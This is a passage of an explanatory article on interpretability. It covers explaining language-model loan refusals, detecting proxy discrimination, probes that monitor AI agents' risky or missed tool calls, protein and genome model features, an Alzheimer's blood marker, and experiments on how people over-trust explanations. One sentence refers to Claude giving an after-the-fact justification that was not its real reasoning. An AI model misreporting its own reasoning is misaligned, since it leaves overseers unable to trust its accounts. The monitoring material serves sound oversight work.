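The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, on the grounds that they are new and changing fast. It therefore apparently doesn't cover a language model that reads a loan file, though it does cover a conventional credit score. According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, generative and agentic tools are still subject to the general risk-management and governance expectations that apply to all banks. One criticism, in an American Banker opinion piece, is that the guidance leaves bankers to sort out many AI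 questions themselves. In April the regulators said they would soon request information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

None of this changes Regulation B, so a US bank must still give reasons when it uses a language model to refuse a loan. It has no specific guidance, however, on how to validate the model that produced those reasons.

### One refusal, explained three ways

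Suppose that Ana, a freelance translator, applies for a car loan with payments of $450 a month. She already pays $900 a month on other debts. Her income over the past year averaged $4,000 a month but ranged from $1,900 to $6,300. A language model reads her file and answers "deny". (The case and its results are invented.)

An analyst traces the difference between "deny" and "approve". The largest contribution comes from a feature group labelled "unstable income", which gets most of its input from the monthly figures and the word "freelance". Suppressing the group changes the answer to "approve".

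She then tries two comparison prompts. In one, she raises every month's income by 15%, which lifts the average to $4,600 but leaves the income just as unstable relative to the average. The model answers "approve". In the other, Ana earns exactly $4,000 every month, and the model still answers "deny", so steadier income would not have got her the loan.

The bank's written rule fits both results. An applicant's debt payments, including the new loan, can't exceed 40% of her income, and the bank counts only 75% of a self-employed person's income. It therefore counts $3,000 of Ana's $4,000 monthly income, which limits her payments to $1,200 a month. With the new loan, they would be $1,350. She would qualify with an average income of $4,500 a month, or by cutting her other debt payments by $150 a month.

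The trace could be faithful and still mislead Ana. The "unstable income" features might respond to any text about freelancers, and the model might use them to discount a freelancer's income even when it is steady. If the bank's letter gave "irregular income" as the reason, Ana might spend a year arranging for clients to pay her in equal instalments and be refused again.

| Explanation | For Ana | For the model reviewer | For the regulator |
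|---|---|---|---|
| Trace: "unstable income" features supported "deny" | Suggests the wrong remedy | A lead to investigate | Doesn't establish the principal reasons |
| Comparison: 15% more income changes the answer | Shows one change that would help | Useful if it holds across many files | Supports the stated reasons; possibly sufficient under the GDPR |
| Written rule: payments exceed 40% of counted income | Clear, and she can check the sum | Gives a standard to test against | Sufficient only if it determined the refusal |

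Ana would probably most like to be told the rule and the two ways to meet it, but the rule is an accurate reason only if the model followed it. If the model refused someone on other grounds and the bank then quotes its policy, the bank is giving a justification, as Claude did when it described carrying the 1. The reviewer can check by testing the model on several hundred applications just above and just below the 40% limit. If its answers change at the limit, whatever the applicant's job or address, the rule describes its behaviour well. Otherwise, the bank can't honestly give the rule as the reason.

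If $600 more in monthly income turns a refusal into an approval, that doesn't make low income the principal reason, because a high enough income would reverse almost any refusal. The analyst also has to vary other facts and compare how large a change in each would reverse the answer.

A less obvious problem is that the trace has no baseline. For scoring systems, the commentary on Regulation B describes ways to pick the principal reasons by comparing the applicant's points on each factor with an average, such as the average for applicants who only just passed. Suppose "unstable income" contributes 1.5 to Ana's refusal and "high debt payments" contributes 1.0. If freelancers who narrowly got loans averaged 1.4 and 0.3, Ana differs from them by only 0.1 on income stability but by 0.7 on debt. Her debt payments are then the better candidate for the principal reason, even though they contributed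 less to the refusal.

A trace alone would probably not satisfy the reviewer either, because she has to approve the model for thousands of applicants. It would be more useful to her after other tests had found a problem. For example, if the model refused freelancers whom the rule would accept, she could start by examining the "unstable income" group. A graph of weighted features would look a lot like the complex formula that the Court found inadequate under the GDPR.

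The bank could avoid most of the difficulty by using the model only to extract Ana's income and debts from her documents and having ordinary software apply the rule. A refusal would then be much easier to explain, because the rule would be the real reason for it and staff could check the extracted figures against her bank statements.

### Discrimination without a feature for it

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders from discriminating on grounds that include race, sex, marital status and age. A model can treat groups differently without representing them as groups, so even if a complete search of its traces found no features labeled with these characteristics, that would not show that it treats the groups equally.

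A postcode is the standard example of a proxy for race. Where people of different races live in different areas, a model that marks down certain postcodes will refuse more applicants of one race. Its trace might run from the postcode through "area with many defaults" to "deny". Every label would be accurate, but race would not appear in the graph. A language model that reads bank statements can draw on many other facts, such as where an applicant shops, her school or the church she donates to. Each might contribute only a little, so pruning could remove them all from the graph.

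Changing only the applicant's stated sex or race in test files can detect a model that reacts to the stated trait, but not one that uses postcode or spending as a proxy for it, because those stay the same. Detecting proxies requires comparing actual outcomes across groups.

Suppose the bank approves 600 of 1,000 men and 450 of 1,000 women. The women's approval rate is 75% of the men's, below the 80% that US employment lawyers have long used as a rough warning level. The gap of 15 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of about 11 to 19 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The gap doesn't prove unlawful discrimination, because the women might have had higher debts on average. The reviewer therefore compares men and women with similar incomes, debts and repayment histories. If a gap of 7 points remains, she looks for a version of the model that predicts defaults equally well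 but produces a smaller gap.

Tracing could help with that last step. If suppressing the postcode features shrank the gap without making the predictions less accurate, the bank would have found a proxy the model didn't need. But the bank would have to rerun the outcome test to know this, because the model might start to rely more on other proxies, such as a school or a shop. Guide Labs based its claim about hiring on one gender-neutral answer, without running such a test.

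Outcome tests can be inaccurate because Regulation B generally stops US lenders from asking about race or sex outside mortgage applications, so banks often estimate an applicant's group from surname and address. The law on unintended disparities is also changing. An executive order of April 2025 told federal agencies to stop prioritising such cases, and in November 2025 the CFPB proposed removing liability for unintended disparities from Regulation B, so a lender needs to check the text now in force. Deliberately using a postcode as a stand-in for race is still illegal. EU law also prohibits unjustified indirect discrimination by race or sex in access to services, so a bank that operates in both the US and the EU will need outcome tests whatever the CFPB decides.

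### What two Barclays analysts measured

The most detailed published work by people inside a bank comes from Hariom Tatsat and Ariye Shater, quantitative analysts at Barclays. They have published two papers under the main title *Beyond the Black Box*, one in 2025 on language models in finance and one in 2026 on agents. In the 2025 paper, they state that the views are their own. Neither paper tests real lending decisions.

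The 2025 paper *Beyond the Black Box* applies several methods to small open models. In one experiment, Tatsat and Shater gave GPT-2 the words "With good earnings the stock price of company will likely" and converted the activity at each layer into a prediction of the next word. The predictions from layers 0 to 4 favoured "fall" over "rise", and those from later layers increasingly favoured "rise". This shows at which layers the preference for "rise" emerged, but not what produced it.

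The experiment closest to credit decisions flags biased wording in loan files. Tatsat and Shater wrote a few sentences with biases about sex, marital status or ethnicity and picked out the sparse-autoencoder features that were highly active on them. They then calculated what share of the active features in a new text were on that list, and flagged texts above a threshold. They report five examples:

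| Loan text (shortened) | Share of bias-related features | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Single mother with irregular income, so high risk | 0.41 | Flagged |
| Men in this age group repay more responsibly than women | 0.40 | Flagged |
| Denied because of high default rates among female entrepreneurs | 0.36 | Flagged |
| Stable job and good credit score, approval recommended | 0.28 | Passed |
| Assessed on income and debt-to-income ratio | 0.25 | Passed |

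The scores put the sentences in the right order, but five invented sentences are not enough to estimate how often the method would miss bias or raise false alarms. Even the two neutral sentences scored at least 0.25, which suggests that many of the listed features respond to loan language in general. The method also checks for biased wording rather than biased decisions, so a refusal that relied on postcode but cited only the debt-to-income ratio would presumably pass.

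In a larger experiment, Gemma-2B sorted financial statements into five categories, from "very negative" to "very positive". People had already labelled the statements according to each company's ability to repay its debts. When Tatsat and Shater boosted a single feature related to credit risk, the number of "very positive" statements that the model labelled correctly rose from 654 to 953, while the number it mislabelled as "somewhat positive" fell from 769 to 473. Among the "very positive" statements that received one of those two labels, the correct share rose from 46% to 67%. This is a real improvement, but the paper reports no comparison with boosting a random feature by the same amount, so boosting other features might have had a similar effect.

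This experiment changed the model's judgements but didn't explain them, and a lender should keep those two uses separate. In another demonstration, boosting a feature for credit ratings and financial recovery raised the model's rating of a company with falling revenue from 3 to 4. A reviewer would want to know who chose the feature and how much to boost it, since that person in effect adjusted the credit opinion.

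Tatsat and Shater acknowledge the main limit, which is that identifying an important neuron or attention head does not always show how much a factor such as a credit score influenced the final decision. Regulation B requires this information. They write that a full explanation also needs traditional methods that work on any model.

### The 2026 monitoring method

The 2026 *Beyond the Black Box* addresses an easier question by testing the two probes that estimate whether an agent's next step needs a tool and how risky the call would be. Reading data counts as low risk, writing a file as medium, and sending an email or changing a password as high. Tatsat and Shater trained the probes on a public Nvidia dataset of multi-step agent tasks and tested them on tasks held out from training. The last two rows of the table follow from their published counts.

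| Test | GPT-OSS 20B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Is a tool needed? Probe on readable features | 75.3% correct | 71.4% correct |
| The same question, probe on raw activity | 81.8% correct | 81.0% correct |
| Risk level, probe on readable features | 90.3% correct | 88.5% correct |
| Risk level if one always guessed "low" | 88.8% correct | 86.7% correct |
| High-risk calls that the feature probe caught | 49 of 69 | 61 of 89 |

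Tatsat and Shater report that the probe on raw activity was more accurate, but they prefer the less accurate version because an auditor can inspect the features behind a warning. Whether this is worth the lost accuracy depends on how informative the features are. The top features for deciding that GPT-OSS needed a tool had labels such as "mathematical expressions, numbers" and "legal and formal language". An auditor would learn little from these about why the agent skipped a credit check.

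The accuracy of about 90% for risk looks much less impressive beside the guessing rate. The probe's value lies in the high-risk calls it catches, and it missed about three in ten of them. (A bank's reviewer would also notice that the main results give an average score across the three risk levels of 0.64 for GPT-OSS, while an appendix gives 0.70 for the same probe. The published counts reproduce the appendix figure.)

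The probe was better at catching missed tool calls. When Tatsat and Shater replayed 760 held-out tasks with GPT-OSS, the model failed to call a tool in 34.2% of the steps that needed one, and the probe flagged about 258 of those 343 failures. A lender could use such a warning to stop an agent from assessing an applicant without opening her income file.

The method would need recalibrating for each set of tools. On a different benchmark, the risk probe rated all five steps of a stock-trading task as high risk. That rating was correct for placing the order, but the probe also assigned a 0.84 probability of high risk to looking up account information.

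Setting the top ten features to zero changed the tool-need probe's decision in 4 of 10 cases for GPT-OSS, while removing random features had a negligible effect. This shows the probe relies on those features. Tatsat and Shater say they haven't tested whether the features control the agent's own choice, which would require intervening while the agent generates its answer.

### Kiji Inspector

Dataiku, which sells software for building and managing AI systems, released an open-source toolkit for a similar purpose in March 2026. *Explaining AI agent decisions with the kiji inspector™* (Hapke and Cardozo, 2026) describes how the toolkit examines an agent's choice of tool.

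A language model first writes pairs of requests on the same subject that need different tools, such as asking for a product's latest version and asking to change it. The toolkit records the agent's internal activity at the token where it chooses a tool, and trains a sparse autoencoder on these recordings. It uses the pairs only after training, to find features whose activity differs between the two choices. A language model labels those features, and an automatic test checks whether each label correctly identifies the specific tokens that activate the feature.

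That last test is stricter than the usual check of whether a label predicts which texts activate a feature. Hapke says in QCon AI Boston's *Opening the Black Box* that treating labels as ground truth is a common pitfall. He says the project covers over 500,000 request pairs in five subject areas, including investment analysis. The toolkit works with Nvidia's Nemotron 3 models and, experimentally, with Gemma 3 27B.

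The claims about the product go further than this procedure can support. Dataiku (2026) promises explanations that teams can "understand, trace, validate, and trust" without slowing the system down. Hapke and Cardozo write that the toolkit shows which features "drove" a choice, and the conference description says the evaluation confirms causal mechanisms. But comparing paired requests finds features that correlate with a choice, and the label test checks only what activates a feature. Showing that a feature drove the choice would require an experiment that intervenes on the feature. *Kiji Inspector*, the toolkit's page on the Python software site PyPI, says the project includes such experiments.

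Neither the launch post nor the press release gives a measured result. The post refers readers to a preprint for the evaluation. It also mentions cases in which an agent chose the right tool for the wrong reason, but doesn't say how many there were or how the team established the reason. The PyPI page says the software is under heavy development and doesn't yet have a stable version.

For a lender, the toolkit's scope matters as much as its maturity. It might help explain why an agent searched the web for Ana's employer when it should have opened her bank statements. But in its letter, the bank has to tell her why it refused the loan, and the agent's choice of tool is at most one step in that decision. A bank considering the toolkit could start by planting known faults in a test agent, such as an instruction to ignore income files, and counting how often the toolkit's reports identify them.

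## Biology: traces as hypotheses about nature

A lender traces a model to find out why it made a decision, but a biologist who uses a trace to learn about proteins, genomes or disease makes two claims. One is about the model, for example that it recognises a certain enzyme by three amino acids. The other is about nature, for example that the enzyme needs those amino acids to work.

The claim about the model and the claim about the enzyme can each be true without the other. The model may rely on the three amino acids only because its examples of the enzyme came from closely related bacteria, which inherited those amino acids from a common ancestor. Or the biologist may be wrong about how the model works but still guess correctly about the enzyme. Interventions in the model can test only the claim about the model, so testing the claim about the enzyme requires new data or an experiment.

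Many published results don't fully support either claim. *From conservation scores to language models*, a review of models that interpret genetic variants, reports that up to 63% of the strongest attention weights in protein models connect amino acids that are close together in the folded protein, compared with 1.3% expected by chance. According to the review, this doesn't prove that the models rely on structure for their predictions. The finding also doesn't reveal anything new about the proteins, because researchers already knew their structures.

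### InterPLM: features in a protein model

A protein language model treats a protein as text in which each token is an amino acid, and it learns by predicting hidden amino acids. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) studied the smallest version of ESM-2, a widely used protein language model. This version has 8 million parameters and six layers of 320 neurons each. They trained sparse autoencoders on 5 million protein sequences and obtained 10,240 features per layer.

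Few people could label such a feature by reading the sequences that activate it. Simon and Zou used Swiss-Prot instead, a database that records what particular parts of proteins do. They compared the places where each feature was active with the places that Swiss-Prot annotates for 433 concepts, such as binding sites and zinc fingers. The score for a match was

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

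where precision is the share of the feature's active positions that have the annotation, and recall is the share of annotated examples that the feature finds.

Simon and Zou had to adapt recall because features are often much narrower than annotations. One feature responds to just two positions in tyrosine recombinase domains, which are hundreds of amino acids long. Its precision was perfect, but its recall was 0.011, which gives an F1 of about 0.02. They therefore counted a domain as found if the feature was active anywhere in it, and recall rose to 1.0. This is reasonable, but users should know that a feature labeled "tyrosine recombinase domain" may respond to only a tiny part of the domain.

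In the best layer, 2,548 features matched a concept with an F1 above 0.5, both on the proteins used to find the match and on a separate set. No layer had more than 46 neurons that did. The percentages are closer, at about 25% of the features in that layer and 14% of the neurons, because there are 32 times as many features as neurons. The range of concepts is better evidence for the method, since features covered 143 concepts and neurons only 15.

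Simon and Zou also repeated the procedure on a copy of ESM-2 with shuffled weights. No feature matched a biological concept, although hundreds matched individual types of amino acid. The matches to biological concepts therefore depend on something the model learned. This control doesn't address the objection from Korznikov and colleagues, who kept the model intact and randomised the autoencoder.

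To test a claim about the model, Simon and Zou used collagen, in which every third amino acid is glycine. They boosted three features associated with this repeating pattern at a single glycine, and the model then gave glycine a higher probability at a hidden position three places further on. Boosting features associated with glycine in general affected only the position where they made the change. This suggests that the first three features represent the repeat. But biologists already knew about the repeat, and Simon and Zou say that it is hard to extend such experiments to more complex concepts.

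Simon and Zou also made some claims about nature. One feature responds to an amino acid in the Nudix box, a short motif found in a family of enzymes. All but one of the proteins that strongly activated it had the Nudix annotation in the Swiss-Prot database. Another database, InterPro, does list a Nudix motif for the remaining protein, so Swiss-Prot was probably missing the annotation. A different feature suggested unrecorded sites where bacterial enzymes bind a sugar compound and magnesium. No database could confirm these sites, and Simon and Zou say the sites need further validation. A biologist could start by changing the amino acids at a proposed site and measuring whether the enzyme still binds the sugar.

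### Evo 2: features in a genome model

Evo 2 is a language model for DNA, trained on genomes from all domains of life. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, developed it with Nvidia and several universities. The preprint appeared in February 2025, and a year later the institute announced in its *Evo 2* update that the paper had been published in *Nature*.

*Interpreting Evo 2* describes a sparse autoencoder that Goodfire trained on layer 26 of the model. Its features include ones for the boundaries between exons (the parts of a gene that a cell keeps when it makes a protein) and introns (the parts it cuts out), for sites where regulatory proteins attach, and for viral DNA embedded in bacterial genomes.

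Anyone can explore some of these features on Arc Institute's public website, the *Evo Mechanistic Interpretability Visualizer*. It covers 100 bacterial genomes and shows features that correspond to known genomic concepts, ranked by how accurately each feature identifies its concept. Many have very high F1 scores. But these features were chosen because they match known concepts, so visitors can't use the site to judge how many of Evo 2's features make biological sense.

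*Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* offers a more systematic test, comparing Evo 2's features with the model's raw internal activity on a range of human genome annotations. The features were more interpretable in 42 of 55 evaluations (76%), but the autoencoder brought no improvement in the other 13.

### Why databases favour what is already known

The usual ways of labelling features are much better at finding known biology than new biology. The Evo 2 team used a concept-first method (Mukherjee's term, from *contrastive feature search*), which starts from a known concept and looks for the features that respond to it. This is efficient, but it can't find a feature for something that nobody has thought of.

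Simon and Zou started from the features, but known biology also influenced their choice of autoencoder. They trained 20 autoencoders for each layer and kept the one whose features best matched Swiss-Prot. They would therefore have discarded an autoencoder that captured more unknown patterns but fewer known ones.

Gaps in a database can also give an accurate feature a low score. Suppose a feature detects a motif in all 100 proteins that contain it, with no false positives, but curators have annotated the motif in only 30 of them. The feature's measured precision is 0.3 and its recall is 1.0, so its F1 is 0.46, below the cutoff of 0.5. If curators had annotated 40, the F1 would be 0.57 and the feature would count as a match.

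Such gaps are common because finding a motif by experiment takes a lot of work. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* notes that by 2025 one standard database listed only about 350 short motifs, and that models trained on such lists are biased toward the motifs already in them.

Swiss-Prot concepts label fewer than 20% of InterPLM's features overall. To describe more of them, Simon and Zou gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet proteins that activated each feature to different degrees, along with their Swiss-Prot information. Claude wrote a description of the feature, then used it to predict how strongly other proteins would activate it. For 1,200 features, the median correlation between prediction and measurement was 0.72. But Claude also had database information about the proteins in the prediction test, so the method probably works less well for proteins that nobody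 has studied. In one description, Claude identified a type of spiral structure that Swiss-Prot doesn't annotate.

Models used to study single cells take the activity of each gene in a cell as input. *Discovering Interpretable Biological Concepts in Single-cell RNA-seq Foundation Models* (2025) describes a method that changes gene activity in the input to find which genes drive a feature. Experts then interpret the list of genes, or software compares it with known biological pathways. The list doesn't depend on existing labels, so it may point to something new even if it matches no known pathway.

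Another way to look for new biology is to rank features by their correlation with a laboratory measurement. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* did this for nanobodies, small antibody fragments that are more useful if they tolerate heat. Some of the features that correlated with high stability responded to known stabilisers, such as disulfide bonds, which is a check on the method. Others pointed to amino acids that nobody had characterised, which a laboratory could test. Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, likewise present features as a source of hypotheses.

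### Circuits in protein models

A list of features doesn't show how a model combines them. *Protein Circuit Tracing via Cross-layer Transcoders* (Tsui, Talreja and colleagues, 2026) adapted Anthropic's method to the same small version of ESM-2, using a cross-layer transcoder.

They used two kinds of task. In the first, a simple classifier uses the model's last MLP output to predict whether a protein belongs to a particular family. In the second, a small neural network uses the same output to predict how mutations affect a protein's function. The data came from 12 sets of experiments in which laboratories measured the effects of many mutations.

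| | Family classification (F1) | Mutation effects (rank correlation) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.82 | 0.41 |
| Per-layer transcoders | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Small circuit from the cross-layer transcoder | 0.73 | 0.38 |

The cross-layer transcoder recovered 89% of the original model's performance on the first task and 82% on the second when Tsui and colleagues held the attention outputs fixed at the original model's values. Performance fell substantially when they recomputed attention from the transcoder's own output.

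The small circuits used about 150 to 170 features on average, less than 1% of the total. They retained 79% and 74% of the original performance, but the search was designed to stop once a circuit reached 70%, so the interesting result is how few features that took. The other 99% may still contribute in the original model, since a different small set might do equally well.

In the circuits for protein kinases, enzymes that attach phosphate groups to other proteins, a feature in layer 3 responds to a three-amino-acid motif that the enzymes need for catalysis. Features in layer 5 respond to the site that binds ATP, the source of the phosphate, and to a nearby loop. A biologist can check these labels against known kinase structures. This is a good test of the tool, but a match would not be a new finding about kinases.

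Tsui and colleagues also used the circuits to design proteins by boosting circuit features and letting the model choose up to five mutations. Designs from the cross-layer circuits scored higher than those from per-layer circuits in 71% of comparisons. But the scores came from another neural network, and nobody made the proteins. That network had the same architecture as the ones used to find the circuits, so it may make the same errors. The measured proteins typically differed from the natural version by only one or two mutations, so a score for a design with five is partly an extrapolation. A laboratory would need to make some of the designs and some random mutants to find out whether the designs work.

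Other groups are extending this kind of work. *Circuit Tracing in Autoregressive Protein Language Models* adapts cross-layer transcoders to ProGen3, a model that generates new proteins. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) studies how protein models detect repeated sequences, and *Retrieval and competition* (2026) studies how one such model starts a protein. *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) applies transcoders to models of single cells.

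### Models built around named concepts

Biologists can also build named concepts into a model from the start, as Guide Labs did for ordinary text. *Concept Bottleneck Language Models For protein design* (2024) presents protein models with a similar layer, in which each neuron stands for one concept and directly raises or lowers the scores of the amino acids. A designer can change a concept's value to alter the protein. The models, which have 24 million to 3 billion parameters, changed the desired properties three times as much as other methods did. They performed comparably to ordinary protein models overall.

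A neuron may encode more than its name suggests, like the "sports" concept that also encodes gender. For example, a neuron trained to represent a protein's electric charge might also encode the protein's family. A designer who used that neuron to raise the charge would then change other family characteristics too, and might wrongly credit the charge for the result. To prevent this, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, propose a training penalty for encoding information unrelated to the concept.

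*scCBGM* (2026) applies the concept design to single cells. It is meant to answer counterfactual questions, such as what a cell's gene activity would have been if the cell had received a drug. Measuring gene activity normally destroys the cell, so researchers can't check the prediction on the same cell and have to compare it with similar cells that did receive the drug.

Named concepts suit protein design better than discovery. The model's builders choose the concepts in advance, so the named part of the model can't reveal one they didn't know to include.

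### A blood marker for Alzheimer's disease

Goodfire and Prima Mente, a company that develops AI for neuroscience, tried to make a scientific discovery by studying a model that detects Alzheimer's disease from blood. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, published in January 2026, describes the work.

Blood contains short fragments of DNA, many of them from dying cells. Some carry methyl groups, chemical marks that help control which genes are active. Prima Mente trained a model called Pleiades on human DNA sequences that included these marks. *Human whole epigenome modelling for clinical applications with Pleiades* describes three sizes of the model. To diagnose Alzheimer's disease, Prima Mente's researchers used the largest, with 7 billion parameters, and added a classifier that combines the fragments from each region of the genome, then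 combines the regions into one prediction per person. They trained the classifier on data from 81 people in a study at Oxford University. About half had an Alzheimer's diagnosis, and the two groups were well matched for age and sex.

Earlier research had linked Alzheimer's to changes in methylation, so the team expected the model to rely on methylation. They trained probes on the model's last layer and found that the layer accurately encoded both the methylation and the length of each fragment. The probes couldn't show what information the classifier used, so the team then trained a sparse autoencoder on the same layer and estimated how much each feature affected the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length.

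That supports the claim about the model, but doesn't settle it. The estimate came from gradients, which measure how the output would respond to very small changes in a feature. Goodfire doesn't describe suppressing the nine features and measuring how much accuracy the classifier lost. The features might also respond partly to something else that varies with length.

The proposed marker is the pattern of DNA fragment lengths in certain regions of the genome. These lengths could plausibly matter because they partly reflect how a cell had packed its DNA and how it died. DNA winds around clusters of proteins to form nucleosomes, with about 147 base pairs (the "letters" of DNA) around each cluster, or 167 including the stretch that links it to the next. Cancer researchers already study fragment lengths for early detection, but Goodfire says nobody had systematically explored them for Alzheimer's.

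To test the marker, the team built a much simpler classifier that didn't use Pleiades. They calculated seven statistics about fragment length in each of 354 regions, which made 2,478 candidates. They resampled the 81 people 100 times and kept the 11 candidates that their procedure selected in at least 90 of the samples. A logistic regression, a standard statistical model, combined these 11 into a prediction. The team tested it on 25 people from a separate group called OPTIMA, who differed from the first group in age and in how doctors had diagnosed them.

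They compared fragment length with two markers that other researchers had proposed: methylation and an estimate of which cell types the fragments came from. Each result is an AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen patient higher than a randomly chosen healthy person. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Information used | AUROC on the 25 people | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
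| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Cell types | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

Testing on separate people was an important strength. *The dangers of data double dipping in assessing the classification accuracies* examines how blood markers for Alzheimer's can look better than they are when researchers develop and test a model on the same data. The lower limit of 0.56 suggests that fragment length carried some information in the new group.

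Goodfire's conclusion that fragment length generalises better than the older markers is less secure. The intervals overlap widely, and with only 25 people, a few unusual cases could change the ranking. The increase from 0.78 to 0.84 is also too small, given the uncertainty, to show that combining the markers helps.

The team also tested the final classifier on people with Parkinson's disease, where its AUROC was 0.51. They suggest the marker may therefore be specific to Alzheimer's. That is possible, but a classifier that had learned a quirk of how the Alzheimer's samples were collected would probably fail on the Parkinson's data too.

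Goodfire clearly states the main limits: the samples were small and came from a narrow population, and fragment length might reflect a confounder instead of the disease. The team was still testing the marker in larger groups when it published these results. On its *Life Sciences* marketing page, however, Goodfire calls the result "the first major finding in the natural sciences" from reverse-engineering a foundation model (a large, general-purpose model). "A promising hypothesis" would be a fairer description until results from the larger groups are available.

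### From a trace to a finding

A biologist can test a hypothesis like this in three steps. First, she intervenes in the model to check that it uses the proposed marker. This isn't enough, because the marker may reflect how the samples were handled rather than their biology. She then tests the marker statistically on new data, without the model. Finally, she runs a laboratory experiment to find out what causes the pattern.

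Suppose healthy volunteers give blood at home and their tubes take hours to reach a laboratory, while patients give blood at a clinic that processes it immediately. White blood cells in the delayed tubes break down and release long pieces of DNA, so the patients' samples contain a larger share of short fragments even if the disease doesn't affect fragment length.

| Step | What she does | Result if handling is the real cause |
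|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Suppresses the fragment-length features in the model | Passes, because the model does use length |
| Statistical test | Measures fragment length in new people | Fails if handling is unrelated to diagnosis in the new group |
| Laboratory experiment | Splits each person's blood into two tubes and delays one | Shows that a delay alone changes the lengths |

The choice of new data matters. Suppose 90 of 100 volunteers' tubes waited but only 10 of 100 patients' tubes did. A test that diagnoses Alzheimer's whenever a tube has many short fragments would be right for 90 patients and 90 volunteers, which is 90% accuracy. Testing new people recruited the same way would give the same result. At a hospital where half the tubes in each group had waited, the test would be right for only 50 of 100 patients and 50 of 100 volunteers, which is no better than guessing.

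A reanalysis of a blood test for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal nerve disease, suggests that this happens in practice. The test used a model trained on the proteins in 704 blood samples. *Confounding by geography and anticoagulant compromises proposed ALS diagnostic model and biomarkers* (Kornilov, 2025) found that the Italian samples came in tubes containing the anticoagulant heparin, while the American samples came in tubes containing a different one, EDTA. The choice of anticoagulant affects which proteins a laboratory detects. About 85% of the ALS samples were in heparin tubes, while all 194 samples from people with other neurological diseases were in EDTA tubes.

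Kornilov's model had an AUROC of 0.951 when he mixed the two countries' samples for training and testing, but only 0.774 when he trained it in one country and tested it in the other. Tube type probably doesn't explain the whole drop, since the Italian data included nobody with another neurological disease and the American data included only 40 people with ALS. Some of the signal seems real, because 22 proteins differed consistently in both countries. Kornilov published the reanalysis himself, had to infer the countries from sample labels, and received no reply from the original researchers.

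Examining the model helped reveal this problem. The tube type ranked second in importance among the original model's 2,869 inputs, which prompted Kornilov to investigate. The problem would have been harder to see if the researchers had left the tube type out of the inputs. The proteins alone predict it almost perfectly (an AUROC of 0.999), so a trace could contain only protein names even though the model was detecting the tube. Suppressing those proteins would change the diagnosis, which would seem to confirm the trace.

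To guard against such effects, Goodfire's team ranked the regions of each person's genome by each length statistic and used the ranks instead of the raw values. A delay that lengthened the fragments equally in every region would leave the ranks unchanged. But the ranks would change if the delay affected some regions more than others, as it might if the extra DNA came from white blood cells, and the delay could then still confound the results.

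A larger study could reduce this risk by processing every sample in the same way and recording any delays. If the marker still worked at several hospitals, and also worked for people whose diagnosis was still uncertain, doctors might eventually use it without knowing why the fragments differ. Someone looking for a treatment would need to know why. A laboratory could, for example, grow brain and immune cells with and without changes linked to Alzheimer's, and compare the fragments they release when they die.

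## How experts misread explanations

A faithful trace can still leave its reader worse off. Suppose a lawyer sees a tidy path from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "six" years, when the correct limitation period is four. She may accept an answer she would have questioned without the path. She may feel that she understands how the model handles limitation periods, though she couldn't predict its answer for Chicago. Or she may not look up the statute, where she would have found the error.

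Researchers can measure each of these harms by counting the wrong answers people accept, comparing how well people think they understand a model with how well they predict its behavior, and recording which checks people stop making. Most experiments have measured only the first. The earlier experiments used simpler explanations than attribution graphs, such as highlighted words or a visible formula, so their results apply to traces only by analogy.

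### Accepting wrong advice

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) ran experiments in which 1,626 online workers judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. An AI advised them. The researchers chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as an unaided person (84% on the reviews and 65% on the LSAT), so following it blindly was a poor strategy. Every advised group saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation, which was a set of highlighted phrases for the reviews and a short written argument for the LSAT.

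The AI's advice made people more accurate, but adding explanations brought no measurable further improvement. On beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time on their own, 89% when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw an explanation.

Those averages combine two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the LSAT, explaining the AI's choice made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The LSAT result is more relevant to a legal tool. No automated method could write usable explanations at the time, so one of the researchers wrote them, including a logical-sounding argument for each wrong option. Language models now readily write such arguments.

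### When a clear model hides its mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments on the effects of showing people exactly how a model works. In them, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Some saw the model's formula, which added a fixed amount for each bathroom, each square foot and so on, while others saw only its predictions. The formula used either two or eight facts about the apartment, but the predictions were the same, so any difference in behaviour came from the presentation.

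In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-fact formula were best at guessing what the model would predict, so they understood it better. But they followed its predictions on ordinary apartments no more closely than people who saw the eight-fact model as a black box, although following the model would have made them more accurate.

The last apartment was chosen so that the model's prediction would be far too high. It had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model added $350,000 per bathroom. People who could see the formula corrected this prediction less than people who couldn't. The second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result.

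The researchers suspected that people overlooked the strange apartment because the formula gave them so much to read. To test this, they gave some participants in the fourth experiment a note saying the apartment was unusual. The difference between the clear and black-box groups then almost disappeared. An attribution graph contains much more detail than a two-line formula, so it could easily distract a doctor from an odd blood result in the patient's notes.

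### Specialists make the same mistakes

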